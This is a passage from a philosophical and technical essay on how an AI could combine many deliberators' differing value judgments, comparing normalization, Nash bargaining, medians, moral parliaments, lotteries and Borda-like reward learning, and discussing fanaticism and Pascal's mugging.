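Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use geometry to define equal say more exactly. If there are two worlds, a deliberator's scores for them are the coordinates of a point on a plane. If the two scores are equal, the point lies on the diagonal and the deliberator has no influence on the choice. Influence grows with distance from the diagonal, so equal say means moving every point to the same distance from it. The idea extends to any finite number of worlds. If the worlds have equal weight, straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation of a deliberator's scores, which supports variance normalization. Other measures of distance support other methods, and using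 the largest gap on any single axis leads back to range normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that this doesn't settle the matter.

Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power. They consider adding a tiny amount of credence to one view without knowing how the rest is divided. If equal say means that each view has the same chance of changing the decision, the right method equalizes the average difference between two randomly chosen options. But a view has more at stake in some decisions than in others. If equal say instead means that the extra credence produces the same expected improvement by each view's own standards, the right method is variance normalization. They tentatively prefer variance normalization because it is the only method that both arguments can support. But Armstrong, who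 worked with them on the problem, wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that in a certain sense the work had failed, because no method stood out clearly from the others.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider the objection to the principle of equal say that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, so a theory that implies little is at stake should be represented that way. This objection is much weaker for deliberators, who are people. But equal say has a drawback for them too, because after normalization someone who finds all the worlds nearly equally good has as much influence as someone who thinks some of them would be catastrophic.

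### Two methods, two winners

Suppose Ines and Omar have scored four worlds. Each scale already runs from 0 to 1, so range normalization changes nothing. For variance normalization, each world has a weight of one quarter, which gives Ines's scores a standard deviation of about 0.426 and Omar's 0.5. The table leaves out the subtraction of each person's average, which would lower every total by the same amount.

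| World | Ines | Omar | Total, range | Ines ÷ 0.426 | Omar ÷ 0.5 | Total, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.35 | 0 | **2.35** |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | **1.05** | 0.12 | 2 | 2.12 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

With range normalization, the AI picks B, because B is perfect for Omar and slightly better than nothing for Ines. With variance normalization, it picks A. Ines likes only one world, so her scores have a smaller spread than Omar's, and dividing by that smaller spread gives her more influence. One argument for this is that Omar would be happy with either of two worlds, while Ines depends entirely on one. An argument for B is that it gives Ines a little, while A gives Omar nothing.

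Omar can also gain by misreporting. If he claims C is worth 0 to him, his standard deviation falls to about 0.433, and B now scores 0.12 + 2.31 = 2.43. This beats A, so Omar gets a world he really values at 1. Armstrong notes that no normalization is immune to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. The deliberators in Christiano's 2012 proposal know exactly how the AI will use their numbers, and if they care a great deal about the outcome, they may think it is right to exaggerate.

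### Adding and duplicating worlds

The result also depends on which worlds are on the list. Suppose the designer splits A into two worlds that differ only in the weather on the first day, and gives all five worlds equal weight. Ines now likes two worlds out of five. Her standard deviation rises to about 0.482, while Omar's falls to about 0.490. The two versions of A each score 2.07 and B scores 2.14, so the AI switches to B, even though neither deliberator cares about the weather on the first day.

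Range normalization depends only on each deliberator's best and worst worlds, so duplicates never affect it, and a new world does only if it is better than someone's best or worse than someone's worst. For example, adding a world E that is worth 2 to Omar and 0 to Ines doubles Omar's range, so his 1 for B becomes 0.5. B's total falls to 0.55, and the AI now prefers A, even though it has almost no chance of reaching E. An AI exploring the far future will keep finding such worlds, and each time, the deliberator whose range grows loses influence over the choice among the other worlds. Armstrong's *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* compares normalization methods partly by how they respond to cloned and irrelevant worlds.

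Variance normalization can handle duplicates if the two versions of A share A's original weight, but someone has to choose that weight. In the four-world example, if the other three worlds share the remaining weight equally, the AI switches from A to B once A's weight exceeds about 35%. The deliberators' verdicts don't determine whether A's weight should be 25% or 40%.

Using anchor worlds is an extreme case of the same choice. If the designer puts half the weight on each anchor, each deliberator's standard deviation is half the gap between their utilities for the two anchors. As long as everyone prefers the upper anchor, variance normalization then uses the same units as anchoring, apart from a constant factor. So a designer who uses anchors has already chosen a weighting that ignores every other world, with the advantage that new worlds never change the units.

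Another possibility is to weight worlds by how likely they are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who work with options instead of worlds, propose weighting them by the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence. These probabilities never change. If the AI used its current forecasts instead, it would rescale the deliberators' scores whenever it learned something. It might then abandon a plan halfway through even though no deliberator had changed their mind and the plan was going as expected.

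Rescaling separately for each decision is easier, because the AI needs to consider only the options available at the time. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every method of this kind can produce cycles from one decision to the next. Rescaling this way also treats every decision as equally important to everyone, so Omar has the same influence over a choice he cares about enormously as over one he hardly cares about at all. These are strong reasons to fix the list of worlds and their weights once, before the AI starts to act, although the list will then leave out whatever nobody has thought of.

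Neither method works if a deliberator's scores spread without limit. If Ines's scores have no maximum, her range is infinite, and dividing by it reduces the difference between any two of her scores to zero. Variance normalization can fail even when her average is finite. Suppose she scores an endless series of worlds at 1.5, 1.5², 1.5³ and so on, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Her average score is

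$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1.5^k}{2^k} = 3, \quad \text{but} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1.5^k)^2}{2^k} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 1.125^k = \infty$$

so her variance is infinite. The designer could cut off the series, but then the cutoff determines her influence. If it comes after 20 worlds, her standard deviation is about 9. If it comes after 40, it is about 31, and she has less than a third of the influence. A deliberator who thinks that some futures are astronomically good would thus have less say about ordinary ones.

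### Deliberators who also disagree about facts

So far, Ines and Omar have disagreed only about how good worlds are. If they also disagree about what is likely to happen, even a unanimous preference can be misleading. Suppose the AI can start a project whose result depends on whether a technology works. If the technology works, the result is worth 1 to Ines and 0 to Omar. If it fails, these values are reversed. Without the project, they get a world worth 0.8 to each. Ines thinks the technology has a 90% chance of working, and Omar thinks it has a 10% chance. Each therefore expects 0.9 from the project, so both want the AI to start it.

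Yet whatever happens, the project will produce a total score of 1, compared with 1.6 without it. So if the AI weights their scores equally and combines their probabilities into one estimate, it must reject the project they both want, whatever that estimate is. It could instead respect their wishes by adding their *expected* utilities, each calculated from that person's own probabilities, which gives the project 1.8. But it would then start a project that it knows will lower the total score it is supposed to maximize.

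Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this conflict is general. Roughly, no procedure that combines beliefs and values separately can respect every unanimous preference unless it gives one member control. Philippe Mongin later showed that the conflict arises even when beliefs and values aren't combined separately. Peitler and Schlag summarize his 1995 and 1998 results as showing that a group's preferences cannot both satisfy the Pareto condition and follow expected utility with a single set of probabilities and utilities. But if everyone has the same probabilities, the AI can add utilities as Harsanyi proposed, and if everyone has the same values, it can average their probabilities.

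According to Peitler and Schlag, some economists respond by relaxing the rationality conditions on the group, and others by relaxing the Pareto condition. Pivato and Tchouante's *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* takes the second approach and applies the Pareto condition only where all members almost agree about the probabilities. This seems right for the project, where Ines and Omar agree on what to do only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the technology. Greaves cites a similar argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference.

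If deliberators only score worlds, the AI can supply all the probabilities. The impossibility results no longer apply, because there is only one set of beliefs. Harsanyi's theorem needs the Pareto condition only for gambles with stated probabilities, and Ines and Omar have nothing factual to disagree about in those gambles. The AI would decline the project and could explain why to them. For this to work, the deliberators need complete descriptions of the worlds. If the AI gives them only a summary, each will fill in the missing details with their own beliefs, and their scores will again mix facts with values.

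The full problem returns if the deliberators judge actions, as in Christiano's alternative definition U′. Ines and Omar would each rate the project highly, and an AI that averaged their ratings would start it. The designer could tell them to use the AI's probabilities, but a deliberator who thinks the AI is wrong about the technology would then have to judge projects by forecasts she doesn't believe.

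## Combining verdicts by bargaining, medians, votes or lottery

If Ines and Omar know that the AI will add their scores, they have a reason to misreport them. In the earlier table, A is worth 1 to Ines only, B is worth 0.05 to her and 1 to Omar, C is worth 1 to Omar only, and D is worth nothing to either. With honest scores, B wins by 1.05 to 1. But if Ines doubles all her scores, A wins by 2 to 1.1. Omar can reply by tripling his, which puts B ahead of A by 3.1 to 2. By inflating their scores, either person can make the AI sacrifice more of what the other wants, without giving up anything themselves.

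Normalization ends this race because it cancels any common factor, but Ines can still change the spacing of her scores. If she claims that B is worth 0 to her, A and B tie at 1 under range normalization, and she has some chance of getting her favourite. In a large group, the most effective report usually gives 1 to every world she likes better than what she expects to get otherwise and 0 to the rest. If everyone reports like this, the totals only show how many people approve of each world, and the AI loses the distances, which were the reason for asking for scores.

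Bargaining, medians, votes and lotteries combine verdicts without adding scores, and most of them need no common unit. They differ in what they require of the deliberators and in whether they produce a utility function for the AI.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Is it a utility function over worlds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | Utility functions and a fallback | A plan, often a mixture of worlds | No |
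| Median or trimmed mean | Scores on a shared scale | A score for each world or action | Yes, if applied to worlds |
| Moral parliament | Votes and deals | One option | No |
| Random deliberator | Utility functions | One person's utility function | Yes, after the draw |
| Borda count | Rankings or comparisons | A score for each world | Yes, but its distances come from ranks |

A designer will also want to know whether a method responds to how much someone has at stake, whether people can gain by exaggerating, and whether a majority can ignore everyone else.

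### Nash bargaining

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two people who can both gain from an agreement but disagree about which agreement is best. In its general form, it picks the plan a that maximizes

$$\prod_i \big(u_i(a) - d_i\big)^{p_i}$$

where uᵢ(a) is deliberator i's expected utility from the plan, dᵢ is the value to i of the fallback (what happens if they don't agree), and pᵢ is i's share of the group. Plans that leave anyone worse off than the fallback don't qualify.

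If Ines doubles all her scores, the product for every plan grows by the same factor, so the same plan wins. If she adds a constant to them, it cancels out because the fallback's score rises by the same amount. The method therefore needs a fallback, but not a common unit or a common zero.

Let D be the fallback, and let Ines and Omar have equal shares. Suppose the AI brings about A with probability q and otherwise B. The plan with the highest product is the one that maximizes

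$$(0.05 + 0.95q)(1 - q), \quad \text{so} \quad q = \frac{0.9}{1.9} \approx 0.47$$

The AI mixes A and B at about 47% and 53%. Ines expects 0.5 from this plan and Omar about 0.53.

No utility function over worlds could make the AI prefer this mixture to both A and B, because the expected utility of a mixture always lies between the utilities of its parts. The AI has to compare the products for whole plans instead of averaging the scores of worlds. A designer who still wants a utility function can derive one from the bargain by dividing each person's scores by what that person gains from it. This gives Ines a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and Omar a weight of about 1.9. A and B then both have a weighted total of 2, so the mixture ties for best, but so does choosing A for certain, which gives Omar nothing.

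These weights also go out of date. Suppose the AI discovers that it can reach a new world worth 3 to Ines and 0 to Omar. The new world scores 6 under the old weights, so the AI chooses it with certainty. A fresh bargain would give the new world only a 49% chance and leave Omar with 51% of what he wanted. A powerful AI will keep discovering such options, so it would have to keep everyone's utility functions and repeat the bargain each time.

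The choice of fallback strongly affects the result. If it were A, Ines would lose from any change, and the AI would stay with A. If it were C, the AI would choose B, which gives Ines her 0.05 and leaves Omar no worse off. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) lists several candidates. The fallback could be each party's worst available result, which gives the 47–53 mixture here, or each party's worst result among the options that can't be improved for one party without hurting another, which gives an even mixture. It could also be a random choice of whose favourite wins, or something external, such as doing nothing. For an AI with control over the future, doing nothing might mean a world without the AI's protection. The deliberators who fear that world most would then be in the weakest bargaining position, because they would lose the most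 if the talks failed.

Nash bargaining protects minorities in one respect, since nobody can end up below the fallback. It responds to stakes only within one person's scores, so Omar gains no influence by caring more about everything than Ines does. Ines can still profit by changing the spacing of her scores, though not by multiplying them all by the same number. If she claims that B is worth 0.01 to her instead of 0.05, the chance of A rises to 49.5%, and the plan's value to her, by her true scores, rises from 0.5 to 0.52.

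The bargain stays the same if we split A into two versions with different weather, or add a wonderful world that the AI can't bring about, as long as the fallback doesn't change. This is one advantage of bargaining over normalization.

### Bargaining between moral views

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply Nash's bargaining solution to a single person's moral views, using her credences in them as the exponents. Splitting a view into two identical versions doesn't change the result, because the two versions' exponents add up to the original exponent. Under My Favourite Theory, such a split can change the result.

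*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* proves a result for choices between two options. If the views disagree and the fallback is each view's worst result, the bargaining solution gives each option a probability equal to the credence in the view that favours it. In the earlier example, a view with 1% credence put Chorus 10,000 points ahead and so overruled the other 99%. Bargaining would give Chorus a 1% chance, whether that view put it 10,000 points ahead or only 10. The paper's abstract claims only that the method seems "somewhat less prone" to fanaticism than maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

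But the results depend on how the AI groups its decisions. In one of their examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She has 50% credence in each of two views, which score the four combinations as follows:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
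| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If Jenny bargains over the two choices separately, she should toss a coin for each, because the views disagree about both and have equal credence. On average, this is worth 0 to each view. If she treats them as one choice, she should let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each view because each gets its preferred outcome on the question where it has more at stake. An AI should therefore bargain over plans for the whole future. But nobody can compute with such plans in practice, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the method gives no reliable way to approximate them with smaller decisions. Expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem as long as the two questions are separable on every view.

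Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main worry is about compromise. James has money to give and is unsure how much animal suffering matters compared with human poverty. Many people in his position want to split the money. If each view values every extra dollar for its cause equally, expected choiceworthiness never favours a split over giving everything to one cause. Bargaining does recommend a split, but it rates tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving the winner everything as equally good, since each view expects the same from either. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would accept the coin. The difference between the two is far larger with an AI in charge of the future, because Omar has less reason to value his 53% chance of B if he ends up in A forever.

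Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness was better than bargaining. In the published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they say it is an open question how bargaining compares with a version of expected choiceworthiness that normalizes the views' scores.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, divides a person's resources among views in proportion to her credence in each, and lets the views trade. An AI could do something similar by giving 60% of the resources it can reach to people who want Gardens and 40% to people who want Stars. This needs no common unit and leaves little to exaggerate, because the shares don't depend on anyone's scores. It suits deliberators who mainly care about what happens in their own part of the universe, but it works much less well for someone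 who wants torture to happen nowhere, because her share gives her no say over the rest of the resources unless she can trade for it.

### Garrabrant's case against independence

An AI that strictly prefers a mixture of A and B to both violates independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant accepts this consequence. He calls an agent geometrically rational if it has a probability distribution over utility functions with limited ranges and prefers gamble L to gamble M exactly when L has the higher value of

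$$G(L) = \exp\Big(\sum_i p_i \log E_L[u_i]\Big)$$

This is the weighted geometric mean of the expected utilities, which is Nash's product with a fallback worth 0 to everyone.

Garrabrant's example is a married couple who must choose a city for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. Bob may also get a job in California, which he would like much better than either city. The following utilities fit the story:

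| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

If California isn't an option, Boston gives a higher product of utilities than Atlanta, 0.20 to 0.12. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob gets the job and they move to California, and they have to decide where to live if he doesn't. If they plan on Atlanta, Alice expects 0.44 and Bob 0.84, for a product of about 0.37. If they plan on Boston, they expect 0.40 and 0.90, for a product of 0.36, so they should plan on Atlanta. The chance of California is the same under both plans, yet it reverses their choice, because Bob already expects so much from California that choosing Alice's preferred city now raises the product more than choosing his.

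The usual objection is that an opponent could exploit them by offering, when the job falls through, to let them switch to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they stick to the policy that was best before they knew about the job. He thinks their concern for fairness across possible worlds is reasonable, and that it also makes sense for one person with several kinds of preferences.

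This answer avoids the money pump, but Bob may still object. He gets neither California nor Boston, and he would have been compensated only in an outcome that didn't happen. The AI would also have to choose when to start counting everyone's chances. Bob has already had his fair chance if it counts from the start of the deliberation, but it should choose Boston if it counts from today. Two deliberators who agree about fairness could still disagree about that date, since each would favour the one that gives them the larger claim.

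### Medians and trimmed means

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) treats an unlikely view with enormous stakes as a statistical outlier. Medians, unlike averages, are not sensitive to outliers. The paper defines the weighted median of an action's scores as a score with at most half of the total credence above it and at most half below. A trimmed mean is a milder option that drops the highest and lowest scores, up to a share k of the credence at each end, and averages the rest.

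In one example, a firefighting robot has time to search only one of two rooms. One person lies in the burning room on the right, and there is a 50% chance that four people are behind the closed door on the left. Under utilitarianism, going left scores −1 and going right scores −2. Under a version of deontology, which judges acts by duties, the scores are −10,000 and −1,000, because the person on the right is clearly in danger. Even with 99% credence in utilitarianism, the credence-weighted averages are about −101 for left and −12 for right, so the robot goes right. Using the median or a trimmed mean with k = 10% sends it left, because the view with 1% credence no longer affects the result.

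Szabo and colleagues also define fanaticism formally, calling a rule k-fanatical if, for any starting set of actions and views, it is possible to add views with a total credence of at most k that override the others and determine the ranking alone. They prove that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k, however small. The trimmed mean resists views with a combined credence of up to k but not above it, and the median resists any minority.

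That is a serious drawback as well as an advantage. Suppose two deliberators each score X at 60 and Y at 55, and a third scores X at 0 and Y at 90. The median favours X by 60 to 55, although the average favours Y by about 67 to 40. The AI will choose X no matter how terrible the third person thinks it is. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once one view has more than half the credence, the median ignores all the others. They suspect that trimming a moderate share would be the best compromise.

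These methods also need more comparability than averaging. Szabo and colleagues assume that all the views share a unit and a zero, so medians don't help a designer who lacks a common unit. For example, if one deliberator scores worlds from 0 to 1 and everyone else from 0 to 100, her scores are always near the bottom and may never be the median.

Medians limit the effect of exaggeration. Someone who scores a world above the median can't raise the median by claiming a higher score. Someone who scores the world below the median can raise it by claiming a high score, but usually only as far as the next person's score.

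Taking the median of the deliberators' scores for each world gives the AI a utility function to maximize, but the AI may then reject a plan that every deliberator prefers. Suppose three worlds are each worth 1 to a different deliberator and 0 to the other two, and a fourth is worth 0.2 to all three. The medians are 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, so the AI chooses the fourth world. But every deliberator would prefer an equal lottery over the first three, which is worth 0.33 to each of them. Taking the median of each plan's expected utility avoids the mistake in this example, but the AI then no longer has a utility function over worlds.

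### Parliaments and random choice

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a moral parliament, an idea that goes back to Bostrom and others, in which competing moral theories act like delegates. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Each theory gets seats in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote. They can make deals like the one between Jenny's two views, in which each yields on the issue that matters less to it. Stakes therefore affect the outcome without any common unit, because a delegate only has to compare what she gives up with what she gets.

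Under simple majority rule, a bloc with 51% of the seats has no reason to bargain with anyone. If the delegates instead vote in a lottery, where an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, others have a reason to bargain for a minority's votes. In Bostrom's version, the delegates act as if the vote were such a lottery, but the person imagining them then does whatever got the most votes. This avoids random decisions and works for imaginary delegates who don't know the real rule. Christiano's deliberators do know the rule, so a majority of them would notice that it can't lose and would again have no reason to bargain.

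The parliament does not come with a formula for predicting what its delegates would decide. An AI would need a theory of what they would agree on, and Nash's bargaining solution is one candidate.

In the simplest lottery, the AI draws one deliberator at random and maximizes that person's utility function, with no negotiation. The rule for delegates in the delegation chain instead averages everyone's scores before choosing. Because the lottery uses only one person's utility function, the deliberators' units don't need to match. Nobody gains by lying, since a person's report matters only if it is drawn. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that among rules based on rankings of three or more options, random choice of this kind is essentially the only one that always chooses a unanimous favourite and never rewards lying.

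Under a random draw, a minority with 10% of the seats gets everything it wants a tenth of the time, but otherwise its only protection is the winner's goodwill. The draw can also miss a good compromise. If a world is worth 0.9 to both Ines and Omar, a draw between their favourites is worth only about 0.5 to each. And if one deliberator in a hundred would choose extinction, the draw carries a 1% risk of it, however much the other 99 object. The draw works better as the fallback for a bargain than as the final decision, because it gives everyone some bargaining power and lets the deliberators agree on something better.

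### What happened when trained agents voted

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, tested voting rules on small simulated agents. Their experiments show clearly how tactical voting can go wrong, though they are old by the field's standards and were set in grids of a few squares.

In the basic version, a trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can redirect it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only those whom the agent actively harms. Ecoffet and Lehman's Nash voting (named after Nash's equilibrium, not his bargaining solution) gives each theory the same budget of votes to spend over an episode. Each theory learns to spend its budget in the way that serves it best. The agent weights the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total.

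In a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always determined the action, regardless of how many people were at risk, because each theory used all its votes on its preferred action even when its preference was weak. When the agent faced two problems in a row without knowing how many people the second would involve, the theories saved some votes if little was at stake in the first, which made the voting somewhat sensitive to stakes.

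A second version added a compromise, redirecting the trolley, which harms two people and scores −2 for utilitarianism and −1 for deontology. Pushing a large man onto the track harms one person and scores −1 and −4, and doing nothing scores −X and 0. Apart from minor artefacts, the agent never redirected the trolley under Nash voting. It occasionally did so when the theories' voting policies were trained without information about which opponent they faced, which suggests that tactical voting partly explains why it otherwise didn't.

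Ecoffet and Lehman compared Nash voting with variance voting, which reads each theory's preferences directly from the trained agent and normalizes them by variance, so the theories could not exaggerate. The agent responded to stakes and chose the compromise when the two credences were fairly close. But when the researchers added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, the agent often switched from redirecting the trolley to doing nothing, even though neither theory ever favored doomsday. The added action increased the spread of the utilitarian scores, which shrank the other differences between them. Nash voting did not have this problem, so each rule failed where the other succeeded. Variance voting prevented exaggeration because the designers had access to the theories' values. An AI that predicts deliberators well might have similar access to their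 values.

### Pooled comparisons as a hidden vote

Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that standard reward learning from comparisons by annotators with different preferences amounts to a voting rule, the Borda count, whether or not the designers chose it. In its usual form, a Borda count gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

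We can see why from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the designer compares every pair of worlds equally often. The scores that best fit the pooled answers satisfy, for every world x,

$$\sum_{y \ne x} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(x) - s(y))}} = \sum_{y \ne x} P(x \text{ over } y)$$

The right-hand side is x's Borda score, the sum of the shares of people who prefer x to each rival. The left-hand side is larger for worlds with higher fitted scores, so the fitted scores and Borda scores rank the worlds in the same order.

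Suppose 60% of deliberators rank Garden first, Stars second and a third world, Harbour, last. The other 40% rank Stars first, Harbour second and Garden last. Garden beats each rival 60% of the time, for a total of 1.2. Stars beats Garden 40% of the time and Harbour always, for a total of 1.4, so Stars wins. Without Harbour, Garden would win by 60% to 40%. The switch may be reasonable if it reflects the minority's strong dislike of Garden. But ranking Harbour above Garden is only weak evidence of strong dislike, and people who know the rule can rank their favourite's strongest rival last to help their favourite win. Anyone who chooses the list of worlds can also influence the result without persuading anybody.

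Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a distribution of scores for each option instead of one number, so that designers can see the disagreement. Designers still have to decide what the AI should do about it.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied how much average utility the hidden vote can lose. They assumed that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on that person's own utilities, with a parameter β that controls how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. They proved that no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2, and that a method that looks for a policy no other policy beats in pairwise votes achieves this bound. Standard reward learning has a distortion of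 at least about β. If training also keeps the model close to its starting point, as is usual, the distortion can grow exponentially with β or even be unbounded.

Choices between two options reveal little about how strong a strong preference is. If β, which measures how reliably people pick the option they value more, is 10, someone with a utility gap of 0.5 picks the better option 99.3% of the time, and someone with a gap of 1 picks it 99.995% of the time. The second person cares twice as much, but their answers look almost identical. Ideal deliberators would have a very high β, and then even the best guarantee is worth little. More comparisons of the same kind won't help, so the designer has to ask about gambles or let the deliberators negotiate.

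### Leaving the compromise to the deliberators

Christiano prefers negotiation. He has suggested that a committee's reflection should include whatever discussions it needs to reach an effective compromise, so that the AI receives one verdict instead of having to combine several. The group might return a function that gives each action a value between 0 and 1. The members could use any method described here, or invent a better one. They could also trade favours across many questions, which would take account of how much each member has at stake without needing a common unit to measure it. With the unlimited computer of the 2012 proposal, they might even be able to check whether someone is exaggerating.

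A critic proposed a shortcut, inferring the utility function that best explains a committee's decisions. If the committee already makes efficient choices, such a function exists and is roughly a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Christiano objected that almost no real committee has reached an efficient compromise. To recover the right function, the AI would have to work out what the members would agree on after further reflection, so the shortcut would still depend on that reflection.

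In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator in experiments with 5,734 participants. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system picked a winner with the Schulze method, a voting rule based on the strength of majorities between pairs of options. The members criticized the winning statement, and the system revised it. The revised statements gave weight to dissenting opinions. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and views within the groups moved closer together.

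But agreeing on a statement is much easier than agreeing on a future. People can endorse the same paragraph for different reasons, and no one loses a large share of the future's resources if the wording favours the other side. The voting rule also used only predicted rankings, so a member who found a statement intolerable counted the same as one who only mildly preferred another.

The designer, not the group, has to choose what the AI does if the deliberators never agree. This choice affects the talks while they are still going on, because everyone will compare each proposal with what happens if the talks fail. A default of "do nothing" gives an advantage to whoever minds that outcome least. A random draw treats the members more equally, but the designer should probably let a large majority first strike out worlds its members consider catastrophic. The designer then has to choose the size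 of that majority, since a low threshold lets most of the group strike out everything the minority wants.

The AI may also be unsure which compromise the group would reach. It then has to average over the possible agreements, which again requires a common unit. The group should therefore agree on what 0 and 1 stand for before it starts to bargain.

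## How unbounded scales let tiny probabilities decide

Deliberators who agree on what 0 and 1 stand for may still disagree about how high a score can go. Suppose 0 is extinction and 1 is Garden, with its ten billion people. A deliberator who likes Garden may well say that a world with twice as many flourishing lives is twice as good. If she means this for worlds of every size, then a world with N flourishing people scores

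$$u(N) = \frac{N}{10^{10}}$$

A galaxy with 10²⁰ such people scores ten billion, and her scale has no top.

Her scale has no upper limit because, however good a world is, there is another for which she would accept a 50% risk of extinction. In an endless chain of such worlds, built like the earlier one, each score is the same multiple of the last, so the scores eventually pass every number. An endless supply of better worlds would not be enough without that constant ratio, since scores of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on keep rising without ever reaching 1. If she also thinks that twice as much torture is twice as bad, her scale has no lower limit either.

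Such verdicts are common in ethics. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, note that on the most natural reading of utilitarianism, improving n lives is n times as good as improving one. Giving extra weight to equality or to the badly off doesn't automatically set a limit, and neither does diminishing marginal value, unless it diminishes fast enough. For example, if a deliberator adds one point each time the population doubles, her scale rises very slowly but has no upper limit.

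### The St Petersburg gamble and Pascal's mugging

The best-known problem for unbounded scales dates from the eighteenth century. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The gamble pays 2 points if this happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Its expected utility is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

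which is infinite. An AI that maximizes expected utility should therefore give up any world with a finite score for this gamble, even though it pays 4 points or less three times out of four. The deliberator who adds a point per doubling has the same problem if the populations grow faster. If the prize on toss n is a world with 2 to the power 2ⁿ people, she scores it at 2ⁿ.

If the AI were certain that no world could score more than 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰), the gamble would be worth only 101 points. The first hundred tosses contribute one point each, and the capped prize for a longer run adds one more. So almost all of the gamble's value comes from worlds that score above 2¹⁰⁰. The AI may think these worlds are nearly impossible, but it can ignore them only if their probability is exactly zero.

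Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007, replaces the coin with a stranger who makes promises. Suppose the AI has just enough resources to secure Garden, worth 1 point. A stranger asks for them and promises to use powers unknown to physics to create a world worth 10³⁰ points. The AI gives this a 10⁻²⁰ chance of being true. The expected utility of agreeing is 10¹⁰, so the AI hands over the resources. If it lowers its estimate to 10⁻⁴⁰, the stranger can just as easily promise 10⁶⁰. The AI is safe only if its probabilities fall at least as fast as the promised prizes grow. The same problem can arise without a stranger, because the AI can think of such possibilities itself.

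### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion without relying on expected utility theory. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on.

| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
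|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | Just under 50% |
| 2,302 | 10²³⁰² | Just under 10% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 2 in 10²² |

Every trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts them all has swapped a certain year for almost certain death that night. The general argument has four steps:

1. Start with any good prize, however large, for certain.
2. Suppose that a slightly smaller chance of some much larger prize is always better.
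3. A finite number of such trades can bring the chance down from 100% to any level above zero.
4. If preferences are transitive, the final ticket is therefore better than the certain prize.

Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts the conclusion reckless, which they say is nearly the same as what the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson calls fanatical. Someone who rejects the second step is timid. For a timid person, there is some prize, and some chance of winning it, for which no larger prize, however large, would make up for a slightly smaller chance. The remaining option is to give up transitivity and say that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first. An AI that maximizes a utility function can't take this option, because it ranks outcomes by number, and "higher than" is transitive for numbers.

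An AI that maximizes expected utility is fanatical if its utility scale is unbounded and timid if the scale is bounded. On Buchak's theory, the deliberators' dislike of risk doesn't change this. With the risk function r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance of a prize is better than a certain prize only if the uncertain one is more than a trillion times as good, rather than more than a million times, but an unbounded scale includes prizes that good too.

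### Expected utilities that don't exist

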